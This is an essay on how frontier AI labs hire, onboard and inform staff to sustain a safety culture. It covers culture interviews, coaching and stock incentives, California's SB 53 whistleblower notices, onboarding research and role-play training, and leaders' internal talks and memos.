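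The applicants in the study also had little reason to lie about their values, because they described them in confidence after their interviews. Even so, Cable and Judge had them rank the statements instead of rating each one. Few people would call themselves unfair or intolerant, but ranking makes them choose between fairness and other qualities they want to claim. A candidate in a culture interview has much more to gain from a flattering answer than these applicants did, and can easily give one when asked "Do you care about safety?"

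An interviewer can use the ranking idea by making the candidate choose between aims that all sound good. On launch night, the engineer might have to choose between keeping a promise to a customer, protecting a junior colleague from blame, sparing her team two more days of work and getting a valid test result. The interviewer could ask the candidate to rank these and explain her first choice. She could still guess which order the lab prefers, particularly if earlier candidates have posted it online, but she would have to defend her first choice against three other decent aims.

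### Rehearsed answers and valuable stock

Candidates can fake a commitment to safety more easily when someone has taught them what to say. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, relayed a Bloomberg report that some people applying to Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded Interviewing.io, a company that sells interview preparation, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. Her arithmetic is sound, since with that raise $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it increases the chance of an offer by two percentage points. Candidates who can't afford a coach can practise with Claude, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

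Preparing for a technical interview does little harm, because a candidate who practises debugging gets better at debugging. Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve at work samples and tests of job knowledge by studying. Practice at talking about moral dilemmas, however, may only make a candidate better at talking about them. A coach can supply a suitable story, suggest where to hesitate, and warn the candidate not to say they would be unhappy if the company's stock went to zero.

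Some coaching makes the interview more accurate. A shy engineer who once refused to sign off on a faulty product may tell the story badly, and a coach could help her explain what she did and why. Coaching weakens the interview only if it helps uncommitted candidates more than committed ones. That seems likely, because most committed candidates would have passed anyway. But no one knows how much coaching changes the results of a culture interview. Follow-up questions limit how much it helps uncommitted candidates, because a coach is unlikely to have prepared them for every detail.

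Money can also change who applies. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any stock. The average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the November listing, but very large holdings pull up that average. Fore reported an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, held more than $100 million each. Someone who joined a month before the listing probably owned far less than the average, but even a much smaller stake could lead someone to apply for the money.

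Before the listing, Dario Amodei reportedly had doubts about newer employees' motives. According to Fore, he was also concerned about whether Anthropic could keep people who were truly committed to its mission when so much money was at stake. Both reports are second-hand, and neither specifies how many employees he had in mind. The listing may have eased the concern about motives, because people who apply now can hope for much smaller gains than those who joined in 2023. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.35 trillion, so a stock grant at that price would grow tenfold only if the company reached $13.5 trillion.

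Stock can also change how a sincere person behaves after joining. An engineer with $40 million in company stock would lose $400,000 on paper if she reported a fault on launch night and the resulting two-day delay lowered the share price by 1 percent. Her wealth might also make her braver, since she could afford to lose her job. An interviewer who met her before she owned any stock could not have observed either effect.

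### Why the applicants matter as much as the interview

Invented numbers make it easier to compare the effects of coaching and money. Suppose 30 percent of a lab's finalists are committed to safety, and the culture interview passes 80 percent of them and 30 percent of the others. The lab hires everyone who passes. Out of 1,000 finalists, it hires 240 of the 300 who are committed and 210 of the 700 who aren't, so 53 percent of its hires are committed.

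Now suppose coaching raises the pass rate of uncommitted finalists from 30 to 50 percent. Or suppose the interview works as well as before, but the prospect of wealth attracts so many uncommitted applicants that only 15 percent of finalists are committed.

| Invented case | Finalists who are committed | Uncommitted finalists who pass | Committed hires per 1,000 finalists | Uncommitted hires per 1,000 finalists | Hires who are committed |
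|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 30% | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| More coaching | 30% | 50% | 240 | 350 | 41% |
| Fewer committed applicants | 15% | 30% | 120 | 255 | 32% |
| Both changes | 15% | 50% | 120 | 425 | 22% |

In this example, the change in applicants lowers the committed share of hires more than the coaching does, even though the interview is no worse. To bring that share back to 53 percent with the weaker group of finalists, the lab would have to pass only 12 percent of the uncommitted ones instead of 30 percent, while still passing 80 percent of the committed. Letting either of two independent interviewers reject a candidate would raise the share to 56 percent, but the lab would lose more than a third of the committed finalists.

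The lab might not notice the decline. At first, 45 percent of finalists pass. After both changes, nearly 55 percent do, because so many uncommitted candidates have learned to give good answers. A recruiting team that saw only the pass rate could conclude that its candidates were getting better, even though the committed share of its hires had fallen from more than half to less than a quarter.

The starting pass rates of 80 and 30 percent are also optimistic. They amount to a correlation of about 0.46 between being committed and passing, which is higher than the average correlation between structured interview ratings and job performance. If the lab's interviewers recognized commitment only as well as Cable and Judge's recruiters recognized values, and passed the same number of people, they would pass about 64 percent of committed finalists and 37 percent of the others. Only 43 percent of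 hires would then be committed, before accounting for any coaching or change in who applied.

Many of the decisions that affect who applies to a lab are outside the recruiting team's control, including how the lab pays people, when it sells shares and which safety promises it keeps. If Amodei is right that many people joined Anthropic for a responsible practice it was known for, dropping such a practice could deter some similar applicants, and its interviewers could do little to make up for the loss. Recruiters can still choose where to look. A lab that found half its candidates through safety research groups and professional networks of test engineers would probably start with a higher proportion of committed finalists than one that relied on people who had read about the share sale.

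### How a lab could test its own interview

None of the pass rates in the example are known for a real lab, but a lab could begin to estimate its own. It would keep each hire's interview score, hide it from their manager, and compare it a year later with the person's conduct, such as how often they reported faults in their own team's work and whether they raised a fault again after someone dismissed it. Ordinary faults would be a better measure than launch-night crises, which are too rare to show much about most employees.

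The lab would have to allow for the people it never hired. If it takes only the top half of candidates by interview score, the scores of its hires vary only 60 percent as much as those of all candidates, as Sackett and colleagues calculate. The lab then needs to raise the correlation it finds among hires by about two-thirds, so a result of 0.15 would suggest a true figure of about 0.25. This large adjustment is justified because the lab chose people by the score it is testing. A record showing only who passed would be useless here, because everyone hired would have passed.

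A quicker method is to interview veterans whose conduct the lab already knows. The lab would choose some who had objected to a decision to their own detriment and others who had kept quiet in a similar position. If trained interviewers who had never met them couldn't tell the two groups apart, the interview would be unlikely to work on applicants. Success would be weaker evidence that it does work, because applicants may be coached to get the job, while veterans already have it and have no reason to be coached.

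Labs also have a legal reason to run such tests. Arthur and colleagues argue that an American employer who uses fit to choose staff is using an employment test, which must meet the same standards as any other. They note that federal guidelines list job performance and length of service as acceptable evidence that a test is related to the job, but not employees' attitudes. This could matter if a culture interview turned away more candidates from one group than another. Cable and Judge found that recruiters were more likely to recommend women than men, even after allowing for grades and experience. A lab could better defend its interview if it had made reporting faults part of the job and could show that people with high interview scores reported more of them.

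## What new hires are taught in their first weeks

Some people who care little about safety pass even a good culture interview, and those who do care still have to learn what the lab expects of them. Onboarding is the lab's first chance to teach both groups. No frontier lab appears to have published the safety lessons it gives new hires, so outsiders rely on a few first-hand accounts, the labs' policies on reporting problems, and a California law that requires labs to tell some staff about their rights.

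### What outsiders can see

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is one of the fuller accounts of starting work at a frontier lab. French-Owen had founded a company before he joined OpenAI in May 2024. A year later, OpenAI had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and he was among the longest-serving 30 percent.

When one new hire at OpenAI arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though the company later introduced one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. Nearly all communication ran through Slack. In a company like this, newcomers learn the norms mostly by watching colleagues.

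French-Owen helped launch Codex, which a team of about 17 people built in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on the last night five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. to prepare for an 8 a.m. announcement. He is proud of the launch, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone cut short a safety test. But a newcomer whose first big project goes like this sees how hard her colleagues will work to meet a launch date before she sees anyone delay one. If she found a faulty time limit at three in the morning, she would be weighing a policy she had read once against what she had watched her colleagues do for seven weeks.

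He also thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assume. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer on the risk that AI systems would seek power. He describes no formal safety training, but OpenAI may have had some, since he was writing about the culture and may not have thought a compliance course worth mentioning.

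OpenAI's onboarding has more structure than his account suggests, at least for engineers by 2026. *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), which draws on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, who runs engineering for ChatGPT, describes a plan for the first 30, 60 and 90 days. The company encourages new engineers to ship code early and take ownership from the start. Managers also meet to discuss how people who joined in the past 90 days are doing and whether they are getting timely feedback. A lab could use meetings like these to ask whether each newcomer has reported a fault yet and, if so, what happened.

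Safety frameworks contain more about reporting problems than about training staff to report them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight governance measures, none of which commits the company to training its staff. One measure lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

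Anthropic promises all staff with regular clearance minimally redacted copies of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Before July 2026, these staff received the reports unredacted. Anthropic now guarantees the full version to at least 200 employees, and it gave the company's growth as part of the reason for the change. Two hundred is less than 4 percent of the 5,300 people it employed in September, so a typical new hire may see slightly less of the evidence than earlier hires did.

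She also has to know where to take a concern. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety commitments. The engineer with the faulty test could reasonably be unsure whether to use the forum or the anonymous channel. AIWI notes that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the safety framework, and that separate policies, which were not public at the time of its analysis, cover other misconduct. A new hire could learn to choose among these routes by practising on examples for perhaps half an hour.

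The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight companies' whistleblowing arrangements in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all received top marks for protecting people who report breaches of safety commitments. But all eight companies scored zero on training. The institute wanted regular training tailored to each role, with extra sessions for managers and investigators.

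The institute relied on what companies had published or told it, so those zeros don't prove that nobody at these companies gets any training. Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy at that point, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but has since released one. xAI said in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its own employees. Even less is public about what new hires learn at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta than at OpenAI and Anthropic.

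### The notice California requires

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is unusual in requiring labs to tell certain new hires something specific about safety. Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must notify "covered employees" of their right to report serious dangers and violations of the law without punishment. The law adds further duties for such companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

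California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm. It is unclear how many employees the definition covers. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Either reading probably excludes contractors, although labs often use them to test models.

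A lab can meet the duty in either of two ways. It can keep a notice on display in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it. The law requires only one of these and applies only to covered employees, although a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), describes them as a single set of requirements covering all employees.

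The choice matters to new hires because only the workplace notice option explicitly requires labs to inform them. A lab that sent its annual notice every January could leave someone who joined in February without one for eleven months. If people joined at a steady rate, they would wait six months on average, which is a long time at a company where the median tenure is about nine months. A court might decide that such a lab had breached its general duty to give all covered employees clear notice. A lab can avoid this risk by giving everyone the notice in their first week.

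Telling everyone would also spare the lab from deciding who is covered, and most employees have some relevant rights anyway. The launch-night engineer is probably a covered employee, because she assesses whether a model can break into networks. She may not be able to show that one bad test creates the level of danger defined in the law, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. But a large developer must comply with its own safety framework. If the framework requires a valid test before release and the lab launches without one, she may have reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and can report this to her manager or to the state's attorney general.

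A salesperson who learned of the same launch is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. But California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Neither law explicitly protects someone who goes to a journalist, and a new hire should know this before she considers doing so.

Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If only a small group can use the channel, the company may find it easy to guess who wrote a report, so opening it to everyone would protect engineers as well as salespeople.

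An acknowledged notice is evidence that an employee received it, but she may not have understood it, and few people will remember the definition of a critical safety incident in their eighth month. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a reference on the California and European rules, written for lab staff and published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A lab could hand it out with the notice, but a newcomer would learn more by working through a case like the engineer's.

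### How much structure newcomers need

In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (1979), John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein described six choices that an employer makes, deliberately or not, when it brings in newcomers. Gareth Jones, a management scholar, later sorted the options into a structured group, which he called institutionalized, and a looser one, which he called individualized.

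| Choice | Institutionalized | Individualized |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Newcomers learn together | Each newcomer learns alone |
| Setting | Training away from the job | Learning on the job |
| Order | A set sequence of steps | No set sequence |
| Timing | A timetable the newcomer knows | Each step comes when someone thinks she is ready |
| Example | A veteran shows her the role | She has no one to copy |
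| Identity | The employer affirms who she already is | The employer tries to strip away old habits |

When French-Owen joined OpenAI, its practices mostly fit the right-hand column. A plan for a new hire's first 30, 60 and 90 days moves a company toward the left-hand column.

Two meta-analyses from 2007 suggest that structured onboarding helps new hires settle in. *Newcomer Adjustment During Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Bodner, Erdogan and colleagues) combined 70 samples of newcomers. Its results broadly support the view that structured onboarding, together with newcomers' own questions, helps them understand their role, feel able to do it and gain their colleagues' acceptance. People who make these adjustments tend to perform better, like the job more and stay. *Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment* (Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina) also linked structure to less confusion and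 a stronger sense of fit. The two tactics most closely linked to good adjustment were giving newcomers an experienced colleague to learn from and affirming their identity.

Most of this research relies on surveys, and companies that plan their onboarding carefully may also treat their staff well in other ways. Saks and colleagues also found weaker effects among experienced newcomers than among recent graduates. The effects may therefore be weaker at Anthropic, where only 9 percent of technical hires are now junior.

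Saks and colleagues, however, found that structured onboarding was associated with a "custodial" attitude to the job, meaning that newcomers accepted the role as they found it. This is the most awkward finding for a lab, which wants its engineers to accept the norm that nobody launches on an invalid test, but not a launch lead's view that a particular test is valid enough. Teaching objection as part of the role may solve this problem, because an engineer who accepts the role as she finds it will then also accept the duty to object. None of these studies tested this idea, but it is more likely to work than leaving newcomers to discover the norm for themselves.

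### The Wipro experiment

In *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?*, Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) tested whether an employer does better to affirm a newcomer's identity or to build pride in the company. They gave one of three versions of onboarding to each of 605 new employees at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing firm whose staff answered customers' questions by phone and online chat.

One group of new hires at Wipro spent an hour focused on themselves. A senior leader explained how working there would let them express who they were. They then worked through a survival problem alone and thought about how they had approached it. They wrote down what was distinctive about them at their best and how they could bring it to the job, and used this to introduce themselves to the others. At the end they received sweatshirts with their own names on them.

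Another group spent an hour learning about Wipro. A senior leader and a star performer explained what made the company outstanding. The newcomers then reflected on which parts of this made them proud to join, and discussed it together. Their sweatshirts had the company's name on them. The remaining newcomers went through Wipro's usual onboarding, which mainly covered skills and general information about the firm.

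Over the first six months, turnover was 47.2 percent higher among new hires who had the usual onboarding than among those who had the hour about themselves, and 26.7 percent higher among those who had the hour about Wipro. For example, if 20 in every 100 had left after the hour about themselves, about 25 would have left after the hour about Wipro and 29 after the usual onboarding. Customers were also more satisfied with employees who had the hour about themselves than with either of the other groups.

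The researchers think people work better, and want to stay, when they don't have to put on an act. In their second experiment, in an American university laboratory, people who had been encouraged to express themselves were more engaged, did their tasks better and were less likely to quit. How far they felt able to be themselves statistically accounted for these effects.

These results warrant extra caution because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. The Wipro paper was not among the four, but a lab should want an independent team to repeat the result before relying heavily on it.

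Wipro's experiment measured turnover and customer satisfaction, but a call-centre worker who feels at ease may be no more willing than anyone else to contradict a manager. None of the three groups was taught a safety norm, so the result gives a lab no reason to drop such lessons, though it does suggest a different way to begin them. Many labs could easily fill the first morning with speeches about the founders and the mission, much like the hour about Wipro that one group received. They could instead ask each newcomer about a time when she spoke up at work, or wished she had, and what made the difference. A new engineer would then learn the lab's norm of speaking up as something she already cared about, and her colleagues would have heard her say so.

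### Training that changes what people do

Factories, hospitals and building sites have taught safety for much longer than AI labs have. Burke, Sarpy, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2006), in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, reviewed 95 studies with nearly 21,000 workers. They sorted the training by how actively workers took part. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, and computer lessons with feedback were somewhat more so. In the most engaging methods, workers practised, for example by watching someone do a task correctly and then doing it themselves.

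Workers learned about three times as much from the most engaging methods as from the least engaging, and accidents and illness also fell more. The method mattered less for safe behaviour, which all three kinds of training meaningfully improved. A lecture therefore still has some use, particularly when the alternative is no training.

Robson, Stephenson, Schulte and colleagues (2012) reached a more modest conclusion than Burke and colleagues in a stricter review, *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, which accepted only randomized trials. Across 22 trials, they found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, symptoms or illness. They also could not confirm that more engaging training works better than a lecture. Burke and colleagues had included studies without random assignment.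 In those studies, the workplaces that paid for hands-on practice may also have had better equipment and more careful managers.

Injuries are uncommon, so a small trial may end before enough occur to reveal a difference. They also depend on things training can't change, such as a machine without a guard. The disasters a lab most wants to prevent may never have happened, so it has to judge its onboarding, like its interviews, by how staff handle ordinary faults.

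Most of this training taught people to handle physical hazards, such as chemicals or heavy loads. Workers seldom have to overrule anyone to put on a respirator, but the launch-night engineer has to repeat an unwelcome point to someone senior, and she is unlikely to learn that from a slide. Although the trials haven't settled the matter, practice is the sensible choice for a lab because, for a small group, an hour of role-play costs little more than an hour of lecture.

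### A first month for a salesperson

A salesperson is a useful test case for an onboarding plan. She may never read a safety evaluation, and she can lose commission by reporting a customer who violates a lab rule, such as a ban on using its model to break into computer networks without the owner's permission. Her first month could include about six hours on safety, less than 4 percent of her working time.

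| When | What she does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Tells a small group about a time she spoke up at work, or didn't, and receives the notice of her rights | 1 |
| First week | Finds the reporting channels without help and sends a practice report through one of them | ½ |
| Second week | Reads three past deals and decides what she would have done before hearing what the lab did | 1½ |
| Third week | Listens to a veteran's customer calls and asks about a deal the lab turned down | 2 |
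| Fourth week | Handles two difficult deals in a role-play, then discusses them | 1 |

Filing a practice report shows new hires where the reporting channel is and what happens after they use it, so they won't have to look for it for the first time on the last day of the quarter with a customer waiting. The past deals should include at least one that the lab now thinks it got wrong, so that new hires don't conclude that the lab's decisions are always right.

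The role-play replaces the usual quiz, which might ask a new salesperson which team handles misuse. She could answer that correctly after skimming a slide. In the role-play, a security company wants to sign a $2 million contract that afternoon, which would earn her a $40,000 commission. The company plans to use the model to look for weaknesses in hospital networks. When she asks whether the hospitals have agreed, the customer says they'll be grateful once they see the results. Her manager tells her to get the signature now and let the misuse team review the deal next week.

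A new hire passes the role-play if she holds off signing the contract, writes down what the customer said, sends it to the misuse team that day, and doesn't back down when her manager objects. If she asks the right question and then signs, she has noticed the problem but needs to practise saying no. The trainer should tell her so straight away and run the scene again with a different customer.

The other deal sounds almost the same, except that this customer has written permission from every hospital and offers to send it. The right decision is to check the documents and continue with the deal. Without this case, a new hire could pass by reporting every deal, and a misuse team that receives a report about every security company will soon stop reading the reports carefully.

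In role-play exercises, the new hire's real manager should play the manager. This takes an hour of his time, and he has to hear the trainer explain, in front of his new employee, why his lines in the scene were wrong. He will then find it harder to say the same things to her in earnest a month later. If he says he is too busy to take part, that may be a sign that he will teach her to treat safety as a low priority once onboarding is over.

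The results can also show faults in the plan. If every newcomer passes on the first attempt, the customer is probably too obviously dishonest, and the trainer should make the case harder. If most of them put the contract on hold but send the report to the wrong team, the lab should fix its reporting page before retraining anyone.

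## Internal writing, founding documents and leaders' talks

After her first month, a new salesperson may go a year without speaking to a founder. She learns what the founders think mainly from their company-wide talks and their writing, some of it from before she arrived. When Anthropic had 85 people, a founder could explain a decision to most of them in person. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that this was impossible with 2,500 people, so leaders had to write or speak to everyone at once.

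### Anthropic's fortnightly talk

Every two weeks, Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour. He brings a three- or four-page document, talks through three or four topics and answers questions. The topics include Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics. The talk is called Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ, a name he tried to resist because it suggested taking peyote. He told Patel that a large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video, and that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture.

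Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, values the talk because staff hear him directly instead of through a chain of managers "six levels deep". If each manager in such a chain passed on 90 percent of what they heard, only about 53 percent would reach the bottom. A manager with a launch date to meet might also leave out Amodei's guidance on when to delay. An employee with nine months at the company, about the median tenure, has had the chance to hear roughly 20 of these talks.

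A talk like this could teach a safety norm well. If Amodei told the company that a launch was delayed by two days because an engineer found a faulty time limit, and thanked her for it, thousands of people would learn that he welcomes such reports. Anthropic doesn't publish the talks, so outsiders can't tell how often he gives examples like this. Safety was not among the topics he listed for Patel, although it would be hard to discuss new models for long without mentioning it.

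Answering questions is harder to scale. If Amodei answers ten at each talk, he answers 260 a year. That would let each person ask one about every 14 months in a company of 300, but only about every 20 years in a company of 5,300. He also has a Slack channel where he responds to staff questions and to worries raised in internal surveys, and everyone can read his answers there.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job" of making everyone feel the mission and trust each other's motives, but he was describing his own work. Six months later, Mills reported that Amodei was worried about why newer employees were joining. In November 2026, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that people at both companies disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models and that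 several employees doubted management took safety seriously enough. Staff may understand Amodei's reasons and still reject them, so these reports don't prove that the talks fail.

### Open notebooks on Slack

Anthropic's head of growth said in a podcast interview that the company gives every employee a personal Slack channel, called a notebook, which colleagues can read (Digital Today, April 2026, citing Business Insider). Employees use their notebooks to share what they are thinking about and working on, much as they might on X. He also said he encourages employees to "argue with Dario".

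Such arguments can show newcomers that they are allowed to object, more convincingly than any speech could. A new engineer might read that a colleague contradicted the chief executive last spring, and see that the colleague still works there. She can also see what sort of argument, if any, changed the chief executive's mind.

But a debate in front of thousands of colleagues favours practised debaters, and Vendrov struggled even when the company was much smaller. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares Amodei's bluntness with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Some critics of Dalio's method think it could make employees more guarded. Anthropic could roughly check for this by looking at who disagrees with Amodei on Slack. Newcomers make up more than half of its staff, so if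 they wrote only a tenth of the objections, most of them would probably be keeping their doubts to themselves.

### What writing preserves

Internal documents can record the reason for a rule along with the rule. Suppose a lab requires every test of a model's hacking ability to run for ten hours. An engineer who knows only that requirement might approve a ten-hour test that gives the model a single attempt at each task. If the document explained that a ten-minute run had once made a capable model look harmless, she could see that allowing only one attempt might also hide what the model can do.

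Amodei similarly told Patel, when discussing Claude's training, that a model trained on principles behaves more consistently and handles unusual cases better than one trained on a list of dos and don'ts. His evidence concerns AI models, but people also find it hard to apply a rule to a new case when nobody has explained the rule's purpose.

A written record also lets newcomers read arguments that took place before they joined, and it should include the losing side. If a lab records only that it delayed a launch, someone who joins six months later may assume that everyone agreed. When her own team is bitterly divided over a delay, she may then think something has gone wrong. If she can read that two senior people opposed the earlier delay, and why they lost, she will know that such disputes are normal.

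Written norms also give newcomers a standard other than their colleagues' behaviour. People who learn only by watching will copy the average colleague, shortcuts included, and the next intake will copy them. If an engineer thinks a test is invalid on launch night, she can show the launch lead the sentence that requires a valid one. He then has to explain why it doesn't apply, rather than just weigh her opinion against his own.

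### OpenAI's Charter and what followed

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

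For a time, OpenAI built the Charter into both its warnings to investors and its pay. In its nonprofit tax filing for 2020, OpenAI quoted a warning to investors in its for-profit arm that its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that the company's pay levels referred to absorbing and upholding the Charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarized her article as saying that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to the text, which Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited "like scripture".

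Putting a document into pay reviews gives staff a reason to read it and managers a reason to discuss it. But someone has to judge who is upholding it. An engineer who insisted on a two-day rerun might believe she upheld the Charter's commitment to safety, while a launch lead could mark her down for delaying the benefits to humanity that the Charter also promises. Tying pay to the Charter also makes it harder to tell whether employees agree with it, because someone who praises it before her review may be doing so for the raise.

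Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. She concluded that the company's public statements did not match how it worked in private, and that competition and the need for funding had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Many of her sources were anonymous, and nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved without its Charter. Still, the company was rewarding staff for following the Charter while its leaders, by her account, were moving away from it.

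These arrangements have at least partly ended. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and it is unclear whether its pay levels still mention the Charter. In October 2023, its careers page listed five core values: AGI focus, intense and scrappy, scale, make something people love, and team spirit. The explanation of "AGI focus" mentioned safe and beneficial AGI, but none of the headings mentioned safety.

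Fidji Simo, who joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications business, described its culture after four months there in *Joining OpenAI at 10*. She wrote that the point is never "just to ship something people love", because products are steps towards AGI, and that staff often debate whether even a successful product would distract from the mission. If her account is accurate, she had learned the purpose behind the Charter, although she doesn't mention the document. But she was a senior executive writing for the public on the company's tenth anniversary, so her account is weak evidence of what an ordinary newcomer learns.

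Simo also wrote that safety at other companies is often the last check before a launch, run by a separate team that acts as a gatekeeper, whereas at OpenAI "safety is everyone's job". She sees the lack of tension between two sides as an advantage. But an engineer who finds a faulty test on launch night has to create some tension. If safety is everyone's job, the engineer's colleagues may each assume someone else has checked the time limit, and she may not know who has the authority to stop the launch. A lab that teaches shared responsibility should also write down who has that authority.

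### Getting people to read

Most internal writing fails because few people read it. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees wrote 100 words a day in their notebook, a newcomer would need about 35 hours to read one day's posts. Those posts may include the argument that would help her most, but she wouldn't know to search for it. A lab can help by choosing ten or so past disputes for every new hire to read in their first weeks, and replacing one or two each year.

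In 2004 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, banned slide presentations from senior meetings and had staff write memos of up to six pages instead. Everyone reads the memo in silence at the start of the meeting because, Bezos has said, busy executives would otherwise pretend to have read it. In his April 2018 letter to shareholders, he called this a "study hall" and wrote that a good memo can take a week or more.

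These memos mostly help Amazon make decisions, but a newcomer in the room also learns much more about what the company values than she would from a statement on a wall. She sees which claims senior people question, which numbers they want and whether anyone objects to a missing risk.

A lab could hold its launch reviews the same way. The group would spend the first 15 minutes reading a two-page note listing each safety test, how long it ran, how many attempts the model had and what the testers were unsure about. If six people read that a hacking test had run for only ten minutes, there is a fair chance one would ask why. The engineer would then no longer be the only person who had noticed the mistake.

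Amazon's success is poor evidence for the memos, because Amazon differs from its competitors in many other ways and nobody ran half its meetings with slides for comparison. Bezos also had reason to praise the practice, since he chose to keep it. The stronger argument for trying memos at a lab is that doing so takes few resources and solves an obvious problem, since people can't follow reasoning they haven't read.

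### When internal writing leaks

Amodei told Patel that he can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei's long notes to employees almost never leak, and could find only two that had. One, from the summer of 2025, was about seeking investment from the Middle East.

The other, which leaked in March 2026, did more damage. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War over the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours of President Trump announcing that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, Amodei wrote a post to staff that attacked both Trump and OpenAI. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat to label Anthropic a supply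 chain risk. Amodei apologized for the tone and said the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO apologises for leaked memo criticising Trump*.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of readers. If each reader has a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing a sensitive post to a journalist, the chance of a leak is under 1 percent with 85 readers, 22 percent with 2,500 and 41 percent with 5,300. At that rate, a chief executive who shared something sensitive with 2,500 people every two weeks could expect five or six leaks a year. Anthropic's staff have evidently been more discreet than that, but any leader whose company doubles in size has reason to write less freely or to fewer people.

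Either response would hurt newcomers most, because veterans already know how the leaders think. Anthropic doesn't seem to have closed its notebooks after the leak, since its head of growth still described them as open in press reports a month later. But in July it started redacting most employees' copies of its Risk Reports, partly because the company was growing.

A lab can limit the damage from a leak by keeping its safety reasoning separate from its leaders' opinions of rivals and politicians. The leaked post would have embarrassed Anthropic no matter how few people were meant to see it. An explanation of why the lab delayed a launch would usually do little harm if a newspaper published it, so the lab has less reason to hide it from a new salesperson.

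### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Leaders can also change these documents. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train its models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and on the Risk Reports.

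Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic attributed the change to competition and a lack of regulation. The argument is that keeping the pledge could have made the world less safe. If one careful lab stops while the others continue, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that stopped can no longer study the most capable models or influence its rivals. The company could also argue that revising the policy openly was more honest than leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to honour.

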